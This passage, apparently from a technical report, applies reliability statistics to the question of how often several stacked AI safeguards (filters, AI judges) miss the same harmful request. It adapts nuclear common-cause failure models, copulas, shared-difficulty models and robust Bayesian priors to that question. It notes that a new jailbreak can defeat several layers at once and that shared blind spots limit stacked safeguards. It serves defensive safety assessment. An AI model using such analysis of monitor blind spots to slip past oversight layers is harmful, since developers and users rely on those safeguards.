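joint failure rate = α2 / (1 + α2) × (λA + λB).

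In their introductory example, one zone of a power network has three faults a year, another has five, and 15% of all faults affect both zones. The formula gives about 1.04 joint faults a year.

Troffaes and Blake then apply the model to a pair of circuits in north-east England. Nationally, about 18% of failures at that voltage were double failures. In a group of 11 neighbouring circuits that included the pair, 14 of 38 failures were double. The posterior mean for α2 is about 32% if the national figure is given the weight of 15 observations, and 37% if it is given no weight. Allowing for all weights from 0 to 15, they conclude that a double failure will happen every four or five years. An AI developer could similarly base a prior on other companies' safeguard stacks and update it with tests on its own stack.

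When the miss rates are far apart, a prior on α2 that ignores them can put weight on impossible values. If one layer misses 1% of requests and the other misses 5%, α2 can't exceed 20%, because a higher value would imply that more requests get past both layers than get past the first. Even after allowing for unequal rates, an analyst still has to decide which pairs of layers belong in the same pool. Neighbouring power lines share towers and weather, but it is much less obvious which other pairs resemble a particular filter and AI judge.

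Data go out of date even for nuclear plants. In its periodic updates, the NRC moved the starting year of its data from 1985 to 1991 and then to 1997 because plants had many more common-cause failures in earlier years. Developers replace AI models much more often than plants replace their equipment, so evidence about an old pair of layers should get less weight, which means a smaller s.

Attackers create a different problem, because they look for inputs that defeat the layers in use. The nearest nuclear comparison is probably extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks several water intakes at once. For failures with this cause, the two-component alpha-factor is about 22%, ten times the generic figure. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should model the environmental event and then the failures that follow from it, rather than treat those failures as random. Analysts writing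 a safety case could likewise treat the discovery of a new jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safety training, as an event with its own probability and its own value of q. Averaging jailbreaks into a general alpha-factor would understate the risk while attackers have one that works.

### Using structural facts and expert judgement

These objections count heavily against a prior borrowed from failure records, but less against one built from what the developer knows about its stack. The developer knows whether two layers use the same base model, were trained on the same data or came from the same vendor. These facts should affect an informed person's estimate of q, though they don't determine it. The experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues gives some support for this, since two agents' failures were less strongly associated when the agents ran different models.

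Nuclear engineers already estimate dependence by scoring a system's structure directly. For gas-cooled reactors, British analysts have normally used the Unified Partial Method, which requires no failure data. An analyst scores the system in eight categories, including diversity, physical separation, operator interaction and safety culture. The method converts the scores into a beta factor, the probability that a failure is a common-cause failure. An AI version might score whether safeguards share models, training data and exposure to the same attacker-controlled text.

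Choosing how much each score should count is the hard part. Rowlands and El-Shanawany report that the British weights came from an analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers, and so have little connection with operating experience. One comparison found that the method gave significantly higher joint failure probabilities than plant data did. Rowlands and El-Shanawany suggest that future work could use the scores to adjust alpha-factors estimated from data. That looks like the better approach for AI, since joint tests could gradually correct a poor initial weighting.

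Until those tests exist, the estimates have to come from experts. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, reviewed the literature on eliciting dependence and note that historical data on it are often unavailable or too costly to obtain. Experts can give useful estimates. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of asking for them in two experiments and found that asking for the correlation directly was the most accurate. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging over several experts and several methods can improve accuracy, though each addition helps less than the one before. Werner and Hanea offer guidance on running a structured elicitation of dependence, including the reasoning errors experts tend to make.

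These results may not extend to rare misses. For two layers that each miss 1%, a phi of 0.05 gives a system risk of about 6 in 10,000, and a phi of 0.10 gives about 11 in 10,000. Few people can reliably tell correlations of 0.05 and 0.10 apart by intuition. It may be easier to estimate how many of the next 100 harmful requests that get past the filter would also get past the AI judge. This gives an estimate of q that testers can eventually check.

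A developer could also test the experts before relying on them, by asking them to predict q for pairs of layers whose joint results it has measured but not disclosed. It could then give more weight to the experts who predict well. A good record of predicting single miss rates wouldn't be enough, because someone can judge separate quantities well and still misjudge how they depend on each other.

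## Which parameter receives the prior: correlation, copula, common cause or shared difficulty

For two layers with known miss rates, any one of the conditional miss rate q, the correlation phi and the system risk determines the other two, so an analyst can convert a prior on one into a prior on another. The choice of parameter still matters, because a prior that looks neutral on one scale can be strongly informative on another. It matters more with three or more layers, because each parameter then belongs to a different model, and models that imply the same dependence between every pair of layers can imply different risks for the whole stack.

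### Flat priors on different scales

An analyst who doesn't know how strongly two layers depend on each other may choose a flat prior, which gives every value in a range the same weight. If each layer misses 1% of harmful requests and the analyst rules out negative dependence, the system risk, meaning the chance that both layers miss a harmful request, is between 1 and 100 in 10,000. A flat prior on the correlation phi from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5. The system risk is 0.0001 + 0.0099 × phi, so its expected value is 0.00505, or 50.5 in 10,000.

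A second analyst, equally ignorant, might think in orders of magnitude and consider a risk between 1 and 10 in 10,000 as likely as one between 10 and 100. This is a flat prior on the logarithm of the system risk, also called a log-uniform prior. Its mean is

(0.01 − 0.0001) / ln(0.01 / 0.0001) ≈ 0.0021,

or 21.5 in 10,000, which is less than half the first analyst's figure. The two disagree even more about whether the stack meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. The first analyst thinks there is a 9% chance that it does and the second thinks there is a 50% chance, although neither has seen any data.

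They disagree because the two scales space out the same risks differently. Risks between 1 and 10 in 10,000 take up half of the logarithmic scale but only a eleventh of the phi scale. In general, when an analyst converts a prior on x into a prior on y, the density of y is the density of x multiplied by |dx/dy|. A flat prior therefore stays flat only if a straight line relates the two parameters. For a given pair of miss rates, phi and q have such a relation. Most other pairs of parameters don't:

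| Scale on which the prior is flat | Expected system risk per 10,000 | Chance that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-factor α2, from independence to 1 | 61.7 | 5% |
| Phi, 0 to 1 (or q, 1% to 100%) | 50.5 | 9% |
| Logarithm of the odds ratio, 1 to 10,000 | 41.3 | 27% |
| Logarithm of the odds ratio, 1 to 1,000 | 27.4 | 36% |
| Logarithm of the system risk, 1 to 100 in 10,000 | 21.5 | 50% |

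The odds ratio is the parameter that Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, recommends for a pair of yes-or-no variables. For two layers it is

(both miss × both stop) / (only layer 1 misses × only layer 2 misses),

where each term is a probability. It equals 1 under independence, and it can take any positive value whatever the miss rates are. Phi lacks this property. If one layer misses 1% of requests and the other misses 5%, phi can't exceed about 0.44, so a flat prior from 0 to 1 would put 56% of its weight on impossible values.

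The odds ratio has no upper limit, because it becomes infinite when two equally good layers always fail together. The analyst therefore has to choose a cut-off, and moving it from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the expected risk by half. The log-uniform prior has the same problem at its lower end. If the analyst allows for layers that compensate for each other's weaknesses and extends the range down to 1 in a million, the expected risk falls from 21.5 to about 11 in 10,000.

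The Jeffreys prior, which is derived from the likelihood, gives equivalent answers on every scale. For a test that counts joint misses among a fixed number of informative failures, it is a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution on q, with a mean of 50%. The expected system risk is then 50 in 10,000 before any joint test. This prior is consistent across scales, but it is hardly a neutral starting point for two safeguards designed to back each other up.

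An analyst should therefore translate any prior into system risk before using it. Someone who proposes a flat prior on phi should be willing to defend a 91% chance that the stack's risk exceeds 1 in 1,000. It also helps to set the prior on a quantity the analyst knows something about. For example, an engineer might believe that an AI judge would probably catch most of what the filter misses, which is a belief about q. Few engineers would have an equally clear belief about an odds ratio.

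### A single shared cause

Some engineers find it easier to think about causes than about correlations. The beta factor, b, is the share of a layer's misses that come from a cause that defeats every layer at once. If two layers have the same miss rate p, and their remaining misses are independent, then

system risk ≈ b × p + ((1 − b) × p)².

The first term covers requests that exploit the shared cause, and the second covers independent misses that coincide. For two layers that each miss 1%, a beta factor of 5% gives a system risk of 5.9 in 10,000, and 10% gives 10.8 in 10,000. Except near independence, b is almost equal to q, so a flat prior on one is practically a flat prior on the other.

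The beta factor is convenient because an analyst can estimate it by identifying shared causes of failure. If testers find that a tenth of the filter's misses involve languages that neither layer handles, 0.1 is a starting point for b. Phi does not correspond to anything an engineer can inspect in this way.

The beta-factor model is crude for larger stacks. The NRC's risk-assessment handbook explains that it covers only failures of single components and failures of the entire group. American plant operators have mostly replaced it with a version that adds parameters for partial failures, and the NRC's own models use alpha-factors. According to the handbook, the beta factor is still useful when a simpler approach is appropriate or when information about common-cause failures is scarce, as it certainly is for AI safeguards.

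Consider three layers that each miss 1%, where two run on the same base model and the third is a handwritten rule. Suppose a shared cause accounts for a tenth of the misses of the two similar layers, and the rule fails independently of both. The system risk is then 10.8 in 10,000 multiplied by 1%, or about 1 in 100,000. The beta-factor model has no good way to represent this stack:

- With b at 10%, the shared cause defeats all three layers, and the model gives a risk of 1 in 1,000, more than 90 times too high.
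- With b at zero, because nothing defeats all three, the model gives 1 in a million, about 11 times too low.

The model also assumes that a shared cause either makes every layer fail or has no effect. But a prompt in an obscure language may make each layer much more likely to miss without making a miss certain, and a layer that catches four in ten such prompts still has some value.

### Requests that differ in difficulty

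A more gradual model assumes that some requests are harder to catch than others. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) develops this model for a related problem. A harness is software that organises repeated calls to a language model. Han's harness passes each candidate answer through a series of gates, each a call to a verifier that accepts or rejects the answer, and returns the answer only if every gate accepts. A wrong answer that passes all the gates corresponds to a harmful request that every layer misses.

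Han gives each wrong answer its own miss probability and assumes that, for a given answer, the gates miss independently. The dependence arises because they all check the same answer. If the first gate misses it, the answer is probably difficult, and the next gate is more likely than usual to miss it too.

Let m be the miss probability of a randomly chosen request. A stack of k layers misses that request with probability m^k, so the system risk is the average of m^k over all requests, which statisticians call the k-th moment of m. Han's main example draws m from a Beta distribution. This one describes how requests vary, not how uncertain the analyst is, so it needs its own parameters, u and v here. The moment formula is

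system risk = u / (u + v) × (u + 1) / (u + v + 1) × … × (u + k − 1) / (u + v + k − 1).

The first factor is the ordinary miss rate of one layer. The second is q. The third is the chance that a third layer misses a request that has got past the first two. The correlation between any two layers' misses, phi, is 1 / (u + v + 1), so the miss rate and phi determine u and v, and the analyst can put the prior on phi.

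Suppose that each layer misses 1% of harmful requests and that q is 10% for every pair. Then u is 0.1 and v is 9.9, and the formula gives the following figures:

| Number of layers | Chance that the last layer misses what the others missed | System risk | System risk under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1 million |
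| 4 | 23.8% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 5 | 29.3% | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

Each new layer helps less than the one before it, because the requests that reach it have already got past all the earlier layers. With independent layers, the system risk falls exponentially as layers are added. Under Han's model, it eventually falls only polynomially, in proportion to k^(−v), where k is the number of layers. When v is small, nearly undetectable requests are relatively common and the risk falls slowly.

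Han works through a case where each gate misses 30% of wrong answers, the correlation between gates is 0.3 and half of all answers are initially wrong. After five gates, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share if the gates were independent. After ten gates, the share is 1.8%, about 3,000 times the independent figure. Going from ten gates to twenty would cut the system risk by a factor of about 3, compared with about 170,000 for independent gates.

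These figures come from the model, not from deployed systems. Han, an independent researcher, chose the miss rate and the correlation, and tested the method on synthetic data with a known answer. The tests show that the estimators can recover the parameters when the model is true, but they are not evidence that real verifiers behave as the model assumes. Han describes measurements on real verifiers as work in progress.

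Han also considers a blind spot, a share w of wrong answers that every gate always accepts. The system risk then approaches w as gates are added, but never falls below it. If 1 in 1,000 harmful requests falls in the blind spot, adding layers that share it cannot bring the system risk below 1 in 1,000. The beta-factor model is essentially the extreme case in which w equals b × p and all other requests are equally difficult.

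Estimating the blind spot w is much harder than estimating the correlation phi. In Han's simulations with 4,000 wrong answers, two verdicts per answer gave a correlation of 0.27 against a true value of 0.30, and three or more gave almost exactly the right value. To test the blind spot, Han compared two cases. In the first, every gate always accepted the same tenth of the wrong answers, so at most 91% of accepted answers could ever be correct. In the second, the gates accepted that tenth 97% of the time, so enough gates could filter out nearly all of those answers. The two cases produced almost identical data with five verdicts per answer but were clearly distinguishable with 50.

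Tests therefore provide the least information about w, the parameter that matters most in a tall stack. Leaving w out of the model amounts to assuming with certainty that it is zero. A prior on w would at least make that assumption explicit, but the estimated risk of a tall stack would then depend mainly on the prior.

Han's model suits repeated calls to one AI judge, or several judges from the same family, because these are nearly interchangeable. It fits a filter paired with a human reviewer less well, because a request that is hard for one may be easy for the other. It also can't represent negative dependence, where one layer tends to catch what another misses. Han acknowledges that following the practical advice to make the gates less alike breaks the assumption that they are interchangeable. A fuller version would give each family of verifiers its own deviation from the shared difficulty.

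### Copulas

Copulas come from statistics and finance, where the variables are usually continuous. To apply one to safeguards, we can assume that each layer gives every harmful request a suspicion score and misses the requests with the lowest scores. A layer with a 1% miss rate, for example, misses the lowest-scoring 1%. The copula C(x, y) is the probability that one layer's score falls in its lowest fraction x and the other's in its lowest fraction y. If the layers' miss rates are p1 and p2, the system risk is C(p1, p2), the probability that both miss the same request.

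Each family of copulas has its own formula and usually one parameter, θ, for the strength of the dependence. Analysts often report that strength as Kendall's tau, which is the probability that the layers rank two randomly chosen requests in the same order, minus the probability that they rank them in opposite orders. Tau would be a natural choice for the prior because it has the same meaning in every family.

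But families with the same tau can give very different system risks. Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009), in *Dynamic operational risk*, use three of them to model banks' operational losses, and explain how they differ at the extremes. The Clayton copula ties very low values together, the Gumbel copula ties very high values together, and the Gaussian copula does neither. In the setup above, misses lie at the low end. With equal miss rates p, the two formulas reduce to

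Clayton: system risk = (2 × p^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

Gumbel: system risk = p^(2^(1/θ)).

When tau is 1/3, θ is 1 for Clayton and 1.5 for Gumbel. For two layers that each miss 1%, the system risk is then about 0.0050 under Clayton and about 0.00067 under Gumbel. The table adds two other common families, and shows what happens if the analyst scores requests by apparent safety instead, so that misses lie at the high end:

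| Copula family, tau = 1/3 | Risk per 10,000, misses at the low end | Risk per 10,000, misses at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Gumbel | 6.7 | 41.7 |
| Gaussian | 13 | 13 |
| Clayton | 50.3 | 2.0 |

A prior on Kendall's tau is of little use until the analyst has chosen a copula family and decided which tail represents failure. With the Clayton copula, switching the tail that represents failure changes the risk by a factor of 25.

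Pass-or-fail tests can't identify the copula family. Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, show that a copula fits a pair of yes-or-no variables if and only if it takes the right value at a single point. For two layers, C(p1, p2) must equal the system risk. Any family that can reach this value fits the data perfectly, whatever its shape elsewhere. For example, a system risk of 10 in 10,000 is consistent with a Clayton copula whose tau is 0.09 and with a Gumbel copula whose tau is 0.42.

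Genest and Neslehova also give bounds on tau across all the copulas that fit the same pass-or-fail probabilities. For two layers that each miss 1% and jointly miss exactly 0.1%, the bounds are −0.996 and 0.9997, so an analyst could learn almost nothing about tau even from unlimited pass-or-fail data.

Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Geenens points out that a two-by-two table has only one free number once the separate rates are known, and sees no benefit in fitting a whole function to it. Genest and Neslehova are more favourable to copulas. They recommend them for simulations and robustness studies, and show that maximum likelihood can estimate the parameter once the analyst has chosen a family. *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) likewise reports that data can identify the parameter within families such as Clayton,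 Gumbel and Frank, but that copulas from different families may fit the same distribution.

For two layers, Geenens seems right, since a prior on q serves the same purpose with fewer assumptions. A copula can also mislead readers, because the posterior for its parameter θ narrows as test results accumulate. That narrowing looks like confirmation of a Clayton copula, even though a Gumbel copula would fit the data just as well.

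Some safeguards produce a continuous score before they make a yes-or-no decision, and those scores could distinguish the copula families, but only with many observations. Zhang and Shields (2018), in *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence*, drew data from a Frank copula and gave five candidate families equal prior probability. They found no clear dependence with 10 observations and the first signs of it with 100, but needed 1,000 to identify the Frank family conclusively. With 1,000 scores, a layer that misses 1% of requests would have only about ten in the region where it misses, so most of the evidence would come from requests that both layers stop easily.

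Scores are still worth recording if a developer expects to change a layer's threshold, because a prior on q describes only the current thresholds, whereas a copula also predicts the risk at new ones. Suppose that two layers each miss 1% with a system risk of 1 in 1,000, and the developer tightens both so that each misses 0.1%. Clayton and Gumbel copulas matched to the original system risk predict new risks of about 66 and 32 in a million, respectively. An analyst could report both. They differ by a factor of about two, and each is more than 30 times the 1 in a million that independence would give.

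### Three or more layers

A stack of k layers has 2^k − 1 − k free dependence parameters, which is one for two layers, four for three and 120 for seven. The 120 are the joint miss rates of the 21 pairs, 35 triples, 35 groups of four, 21 groups of five, 7 groups of six and the whole stack.

This count also applies to copulas. The copula of two yes-or-no variables matters at only one point, but with three layers it matters at four, one for each pair and one for the triple. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), a paper on the artificial deletion of data, incorrectly states that the copula matters at only one point for any number of yes-or-no variables.

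No one is likely to write down a sensible prior on 120 numbers, so an analyst needs a simpler model, which fills in the missing numbers by assumption. The effect can be large even for three layers. Suppose each layer misses 1% and testers know that every pair jointly misses exactly 10 in 10,000. Four models that match these figures perfectly give different risks for the stack:

| Model | Risk per 10,000, any two layers | Risk per 10,000, all three layers |
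|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | 10 | 9.2 |
| Clayton copula | 10 | 2.1 |
| Shared difficulty with a Beta distribution | 10 | 1.8 |
| Gumbel copula | 10 | 1.6 |

The pair results alone are consistent with any rate from 0 to 10 in 10,000. Han cites a proof by Chen (2026) that, similarly, correlations between pairs of language models can't determine how often all the models in a group fail together.

Choosing a model is therefore a prior judgement. In this example, it changes the estimated risk by a factor of more than five, even when the testers know everything about the pairs. An analyst could assign probabilities to the models, much as Zhang and Shields do for copula families. Equal weights on the beta-factor and shared-difficulty models would give an expected risk of about 5.5 in 10,000. But if both models start with the same prior on the pair risk, only tests of all three layers together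 can change those weights, however many pair tests are run.

The available models differ mainly in what they leave out:

| What receives the prior | Dependence parameters for seven layers | What the model assumes away |
|---|---|---|
| Phi for every pair | 21 | Nothing about pairs, but it gives no risk for the whole stack |
| One-factor Gaussian copula | 7 | More than one shared cause, and strong dependence at the extremes |
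| Alpha-factors | 6 | Differences between layers |
| Shared difficulty, with a blind spot | 2 | Differences between layers, and negative dependence |
| Beta factor | 1 | Partial failures, and causes that defeat a layer only sometimes |
| Clayton or Gumbel copula | 1 | Differences in how strongly each pair depends on each other |

The one-factor copula, which Peters and colleagues use as an example, gives each variable its own sensitivity to a single common influence. An analyst could give a layer that shares the target model's weights a high sensitivity and a handwritten rule a low one. This is the simplest of these models that lets the layers differ, so it is probably the most natural starting point for a mixed stack. However, a Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so it may understate the risk from an attack that reliably defeats every layer. To account for such attacks, an analyst could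 add a blind spot with its own prior.

The beta factor makes more sense for two or three similar layers with one obvious shared weakness and few test results. It is conservative for larger stacks as long as b includes causes that defeat only some of the layers, and that conservatism may be acceptable in a safety case. Shared difficulty is the better choice for a judge that a developer calls several times. Alpha-factors need a pool of failure records that AI developers don't yet have.

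Banking regulation offers a precedent for who has to justify a model of dependence. Under the Basel II rules, as Peters and colleagues describe them, a bank that calculated its own capital requirement for operational risk had to add up the amounts for its separate risks, which in effect assumed complete dependence. It could use its own correlations only if it satisfied the national supervisor that they were sound and allowed for their uncertainty, particularly in periods of stress. A regulator of AI safeguards could similarly require evidence for any model that gives a lower risk than the beta-factor model does.

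Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by treating a stack of many safeguards as two layers. They could count the first six safeguards as one layer, which misses a request only if all six do, and the final judge as the other. The judge's miss rate on requests that get past the first layer then describes the remaining dependence, and the analyst needs a prior only on that rate. However, the first six safeguards may together let through very few requests on which to test the judge.

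## The case for a set of priors

Two analysts who know nothing about the dependence between two layers can reasonably start from different priors. In the running example, a flat prior on phi gives an expected system risk of 50.5 in 10,000, while a flat prior on the logarithm of the risk gives 21.5 in 10,000. According to robust Bayesian analysis, analysts with several defensible priors should update all of them and report the range of answers, without having to settle which prior is right.

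Suppose testers then find 100 requests that the first layer misses, and the second layer misses 3 of them. The first prior now gives an expected risk of 4.0 in 10,000 and the second gives 3.2. The two answers differed by more than a factor of two before the tests, but the remaining difference is too small to affect most decisions. Any weighted mixture of the two priors gives an answer between 3.2 and 4.0.

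Analysts can read such a range in two ways. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems Under Prior-Data Conflict*, explain that a robust Bayesian uses it as a check, and carries on with a single answer if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to the prior. They prefer the reading from the theory of imprecise probability, in which the range is the result and its width shows how much the analyst knows. When the range is wide, the check has failed under the first reading, but under the second the range is an accurate report of limited knowledge.

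### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a set of priors for count data. As Troffaes and colleagues describe his approach, an analyst with no prior information starts by fixing the learning parameter, s, of a Dirichlet prior and letting the prior means take every possible value.

For two layers, this gives a set of Beta priors on q, the conditional miss rate. If the second layer misses k of n informative failures, the posterior mean of q lies between

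k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s).

Each prior in the set is equivalent to s observations. At the lower end of the range, all s are requests that the second layer stopped, and at the upper end, all s are joint misses. Before any tests, the range is 0 to 100%. With s at 2 and 3 joint misses among 100 informative failures, the range is 2.9% to 4.9%, so the expected system risk is between 2.9 and 4.9 in 10,000.

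This range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior mean, but it leaves out most of the sampling error, so it should not be mistaken for a confidence interval. The exact 95% confidence interval from the same data runs from 0.6 to 8.5 in 10,000, about four times as wide. A safety case that reported only the range of means would look more certain than it should. Troffaes and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, for their sets of priors.

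### Four components and 36 failures

Sets of priors are most useful when some of the counts are zero. Troffaes and colleagues take an example from Dana Kelly and Corwin Atwood, in which a system has four redundant components and 36 recorded failure events. In 35 events only one component failed, and in the other event two failed. No event involved three or four components. Before seeing these records, the analyst expected one, two, three and four components to fail in 95%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% of events, respectively.

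The important number is α4, the share of failure events that disable all four components. Since the records contain no such event, the estimate comes entirely from the prior:

posterior mean of α4 = s × t4 / (36 + s),

where t4 is the prior mean of α4. Four choices of prior give very different results:

- **Specified means, s = 2:** This uses the analyst's expected shares with a common default for the learning parameter.
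- **Kelly and Atwood's prior:** This has the same means, but Kelly and Atwood looked for the least informative Dirichlet prior that has them. In this example, their method sets s at about 1 / (2 × (1 − 0.95)), which is 10.
- **Jeffreys prior:** This ignores the analyst's expectations and adds half an observation to each of the four counts, so s is 2.
- **Uniform prior:** This adds one observation to each count, so s is 4.

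| Prior | Posterior mean of α1 | Posterior mean of α4 | Risk per 10,000 that four layers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified means, s = 2 | 0.971 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| Kelly and Atwood | 0.967 | 0.0011 | 0.4 |
| Jeffreys | 0.934 | 0.013 | 4.8 |
| Uniform | 0.900 | 0.025 | 8.5 |

The last column applies the estimates to four identical layers that each miss 1% of harmful requests. The figures are approximate because they are calculated by putting the posterior means into the alpha-factor formula. The four priors give similar estimates for single failures, but their estimates of α4 differ by up to a factor of 95. If a regulator's limit were 1 in 10,000, the stack would pass under the first two priors and fail under the other two.

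The Jeffreys row corrects an error in the paper, whose estimates under that prior add up to 0.95 instead of 1. Troffaes and colleagues set s to 4 and give each of the four shares a prior mean of 0.125, so the prior means add up to 0.5 when they should also add up to 1. The correct values are 2 for s and 0.25 for each prior mean, which raise the estimate of α4 from 0.0125 to 0.013.

Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming". Kelly and Atwood had compared many priors, and thought their own influenced the posterior too strongly where counts were zero. But an analyst doesn't have to take all four priors equally seriously. Under the uniform prior, a failure event is as likely to disable all four components as to disable just one, and few engineers would defend that assumption for pumps or for safeguards. A set of priors should contain those that an informed person could hold,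 and there are fewer of these than there are priors with standard names.

### Choosing a range for the learning parameter

Troffaes and colleagues keep the analyst's expected shares and vary the learning parameter. They reject a fixed s of 2 because it makes the estimate fall too fast when a count is zero. After 36 events, none of which disabled all four components, the estimate of α4 drops from 0.5% to 0.026%. A large s prevents this, but it would also make the analyst slow to react if several components began to fail together. They therefore use a range of values for s and find its ends by asking the analyst two questions about imaginary data:

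- How many single failures in a row would make you halve your upper probability of a multiple failure?
- How many multiple failures in a row would make you halve your lower probability of a single failure?

The first answer is the largest value of s, because m single failures reduce an upper probability of t to s × t / (m + s), which is half of t when m equals s. By the same reasoning, the second answer is the smallest value of s. Troffaes and colleagues think 10 is a reasonable largest value and 1 a reasonable smallest value for this example.

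With s between 1 and 10, the posterior mean of α4 lies between 0.005 / 37 (0.00014) and 0.05 / 46 (0.00109). If the analyst treats the 0.5% as an upper limit on the prior mean rather than an exact value, the lower end falls to zero and the upper end stays the same.

Developers could ask their engineers similar questions. Suppose an engineer thinks that an AI judge misses at most 15% of the requests that get past the filter, and would halve that figure after seeing the judge stop 20 such requests in a row. The largest s is then 20. Most engineers would find such questions easier to answer than questions about the parameters of a Beta distribution.

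An analyst can also allow for uncertainty about the separate miss rates. Troffaes and colleagues give an example with made-up but realistic figures for two power lines that supply the same customers. In the example, national statistics show that each line's failure rate is within 50% of 0.35 a year and that the share of double failures is between 10% and 20%. Over 12 years the two lines had 11 failure events, 3 of them double. Combining the two ranges gives between 0.19 and 0.24 double failures a year. For safeguards, if the first layer misses between 0.8% and 1.2% of harmful requests and q is between 2.9% and 4.9%, the system risk is between 2.4 and 5.9 in 10,000.

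### When the data contradict the prior

A range for s also changes what happens when the test results are surprising. Suppose one analyst expects q to be 10% and gives this the weight of 20 observations, which is a Beta(2, 18) prior. Testers find 20 informative failures and the second layer misses 10 of them, five times as many as the analyst expected. The posterior is Beta(12, 28), with a mean of 30%. A second analyst expects 30%, gives this the same weight, and sees the second layer miss 6 of 20. That posterior is also Beta(12, 28), even though the results matched only the second analyst's expectation.

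Walter and Coolen call the first analyst's situation prior-data conflict. In their example, an expert expects components to last 9 weeks on average, and this expectation is given the weight of two observations. Two components then fail after 1 and 2 weeks. The posterior mean lifetime is 6.4 weeks, which neither the expert nor the data supported, and the posterior is narrower than the prior. They point out that priors that keep the same form when updated, including the Beta and Dirichlet families, generally average in this way.

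A set of priors with a fixed s doesn't solve the problem, because the width of its range depends on the number of observations and not on what they are. A set in which s also varies does respond to the conflict:

| Prior mean of q | Joint misses among 20 informative failures | Posterior range, s = 20 | Posterior range, s from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 2 | 7.5% to 12.5% | 7.5% to 12.5% |
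| 5% to 15% | 10 | 27.5% to 32.5% | 27.5% to 46.8% |
| 25% to 35% | 6 | 27.5% to 32.5% | 27.5% to 32.5% |

In the second row, the observed share of 50% lies far above the prior range. Estimates from priors with a large s stay near their prior values, while those from priors with a small s move most of the way to 50%, so the range widens. When the observed share lies inside the prior range, the largest s determines both ends.

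This behaviour suits safeguards, because a burst of joint misses might mean that attackers have found a shared weakness, or only that the testers chose unusual prompts. The analyst should be less certain until someone finds out which. A single prior would give 30% in both cases.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The sets so far contain only Beta or Dirichlet priors, and an analyst may have no reason to think the right prior belongs to either family. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011 for safety-critical software, drops that restriction. The analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst result.

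Suppose a developer can defend just one belief about two layers, that there is an 80% chance that q is at most 5%. The regulator wants q to be at most 10%, which keeps the system risk within 1 in 1,000. Testers find n informative failures, and the second layer stops them all. The worst prior puts its 80% at exactly 5%, because that value makes a run of stops least likely and so gains least from the tests. It puts the remaining 20% just above 10%, the unacceptable value that best explains the run. The developer's confidence that q is at most 10% is therefore at least

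0.8 × 0.95^n / (0.8 × 0.95^n + 0.2 × 0.9^n).

Across the set, the lowest probability that q is at most 10% is 80% before testing. It passes 95% after 29 informative failures (about 2,900 harmful requests) and 99% after 60 (about 6,000 requests). A Beta(1, 31.4) prior also gives an 80% chance that q is at most 5%, but it puts the chance that q is at most 10% at 96% before anyone runs a test. The extra confidence comes entirely from the shape of the Beta distribution, which the developer never had to defend.

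Avoiding such assumptions takes a lot more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor protection system. An assessor wants a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46 demands correctly. If the prior on its failure probability is uniform, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. In the conservative version, the assessor keeps only the weights that the uniform prior gives to failure probabilities below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The software then needs 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many. If it fails once, the totals rise to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 in the conservative version.

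The worst prior usually puts all its weight on a few isolated values. It might imply, for example, that q must be either 5% or slightly above 10%, which nobody believes. Salako and Muhammad reply that such a prior doesn't represent the assessor's beliefs, only an interpretation that the stated beliefs don't rule out. An assessor who finds it absurd can state and defend a further belief that excludes it.

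A belief that seems too obvious to mention can therefore determine the guaranteed confidence. In the example above, suppose that the second layer misses 1 of 100 informative failures. The developer is 80% confident that q is at most 5%, which allows q to be exactly zero. The worst prior puts all of that 80% on zero, which a single joint miss rules out, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. But if the developer can also defend the claim that q is at least 0.1%, the guaranteed confidence is 99.8%. It is odd for a safety claim to depend on admitting that the second layer is imperfect, but that admission is easy to defend.

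Salako and Muhammad find the same effect in their setting. If the assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into only two intervals, one observed failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, no matter how many successes are also observed. They don't regard this as excessive caution, because the assessor's beliefs are too weak to rule out software that nearly always fails.

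### Doubts about whether tests are independent

The same method can handle doubts about the tests. The formula for updating q treats each informative failure as a separate trial, but if testers produce 100 such failures by rewording a single jailbreak, the results may provide little more evidence than one trial would.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this problem for a single piece of software, so the unknown dependence is between successive tests rather than between layers. Their model's two parameters are the probability that the software fails on a demand and the probability that it fails on the demand right after a failure. The tests are independent when the two are equal. If the second is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes.

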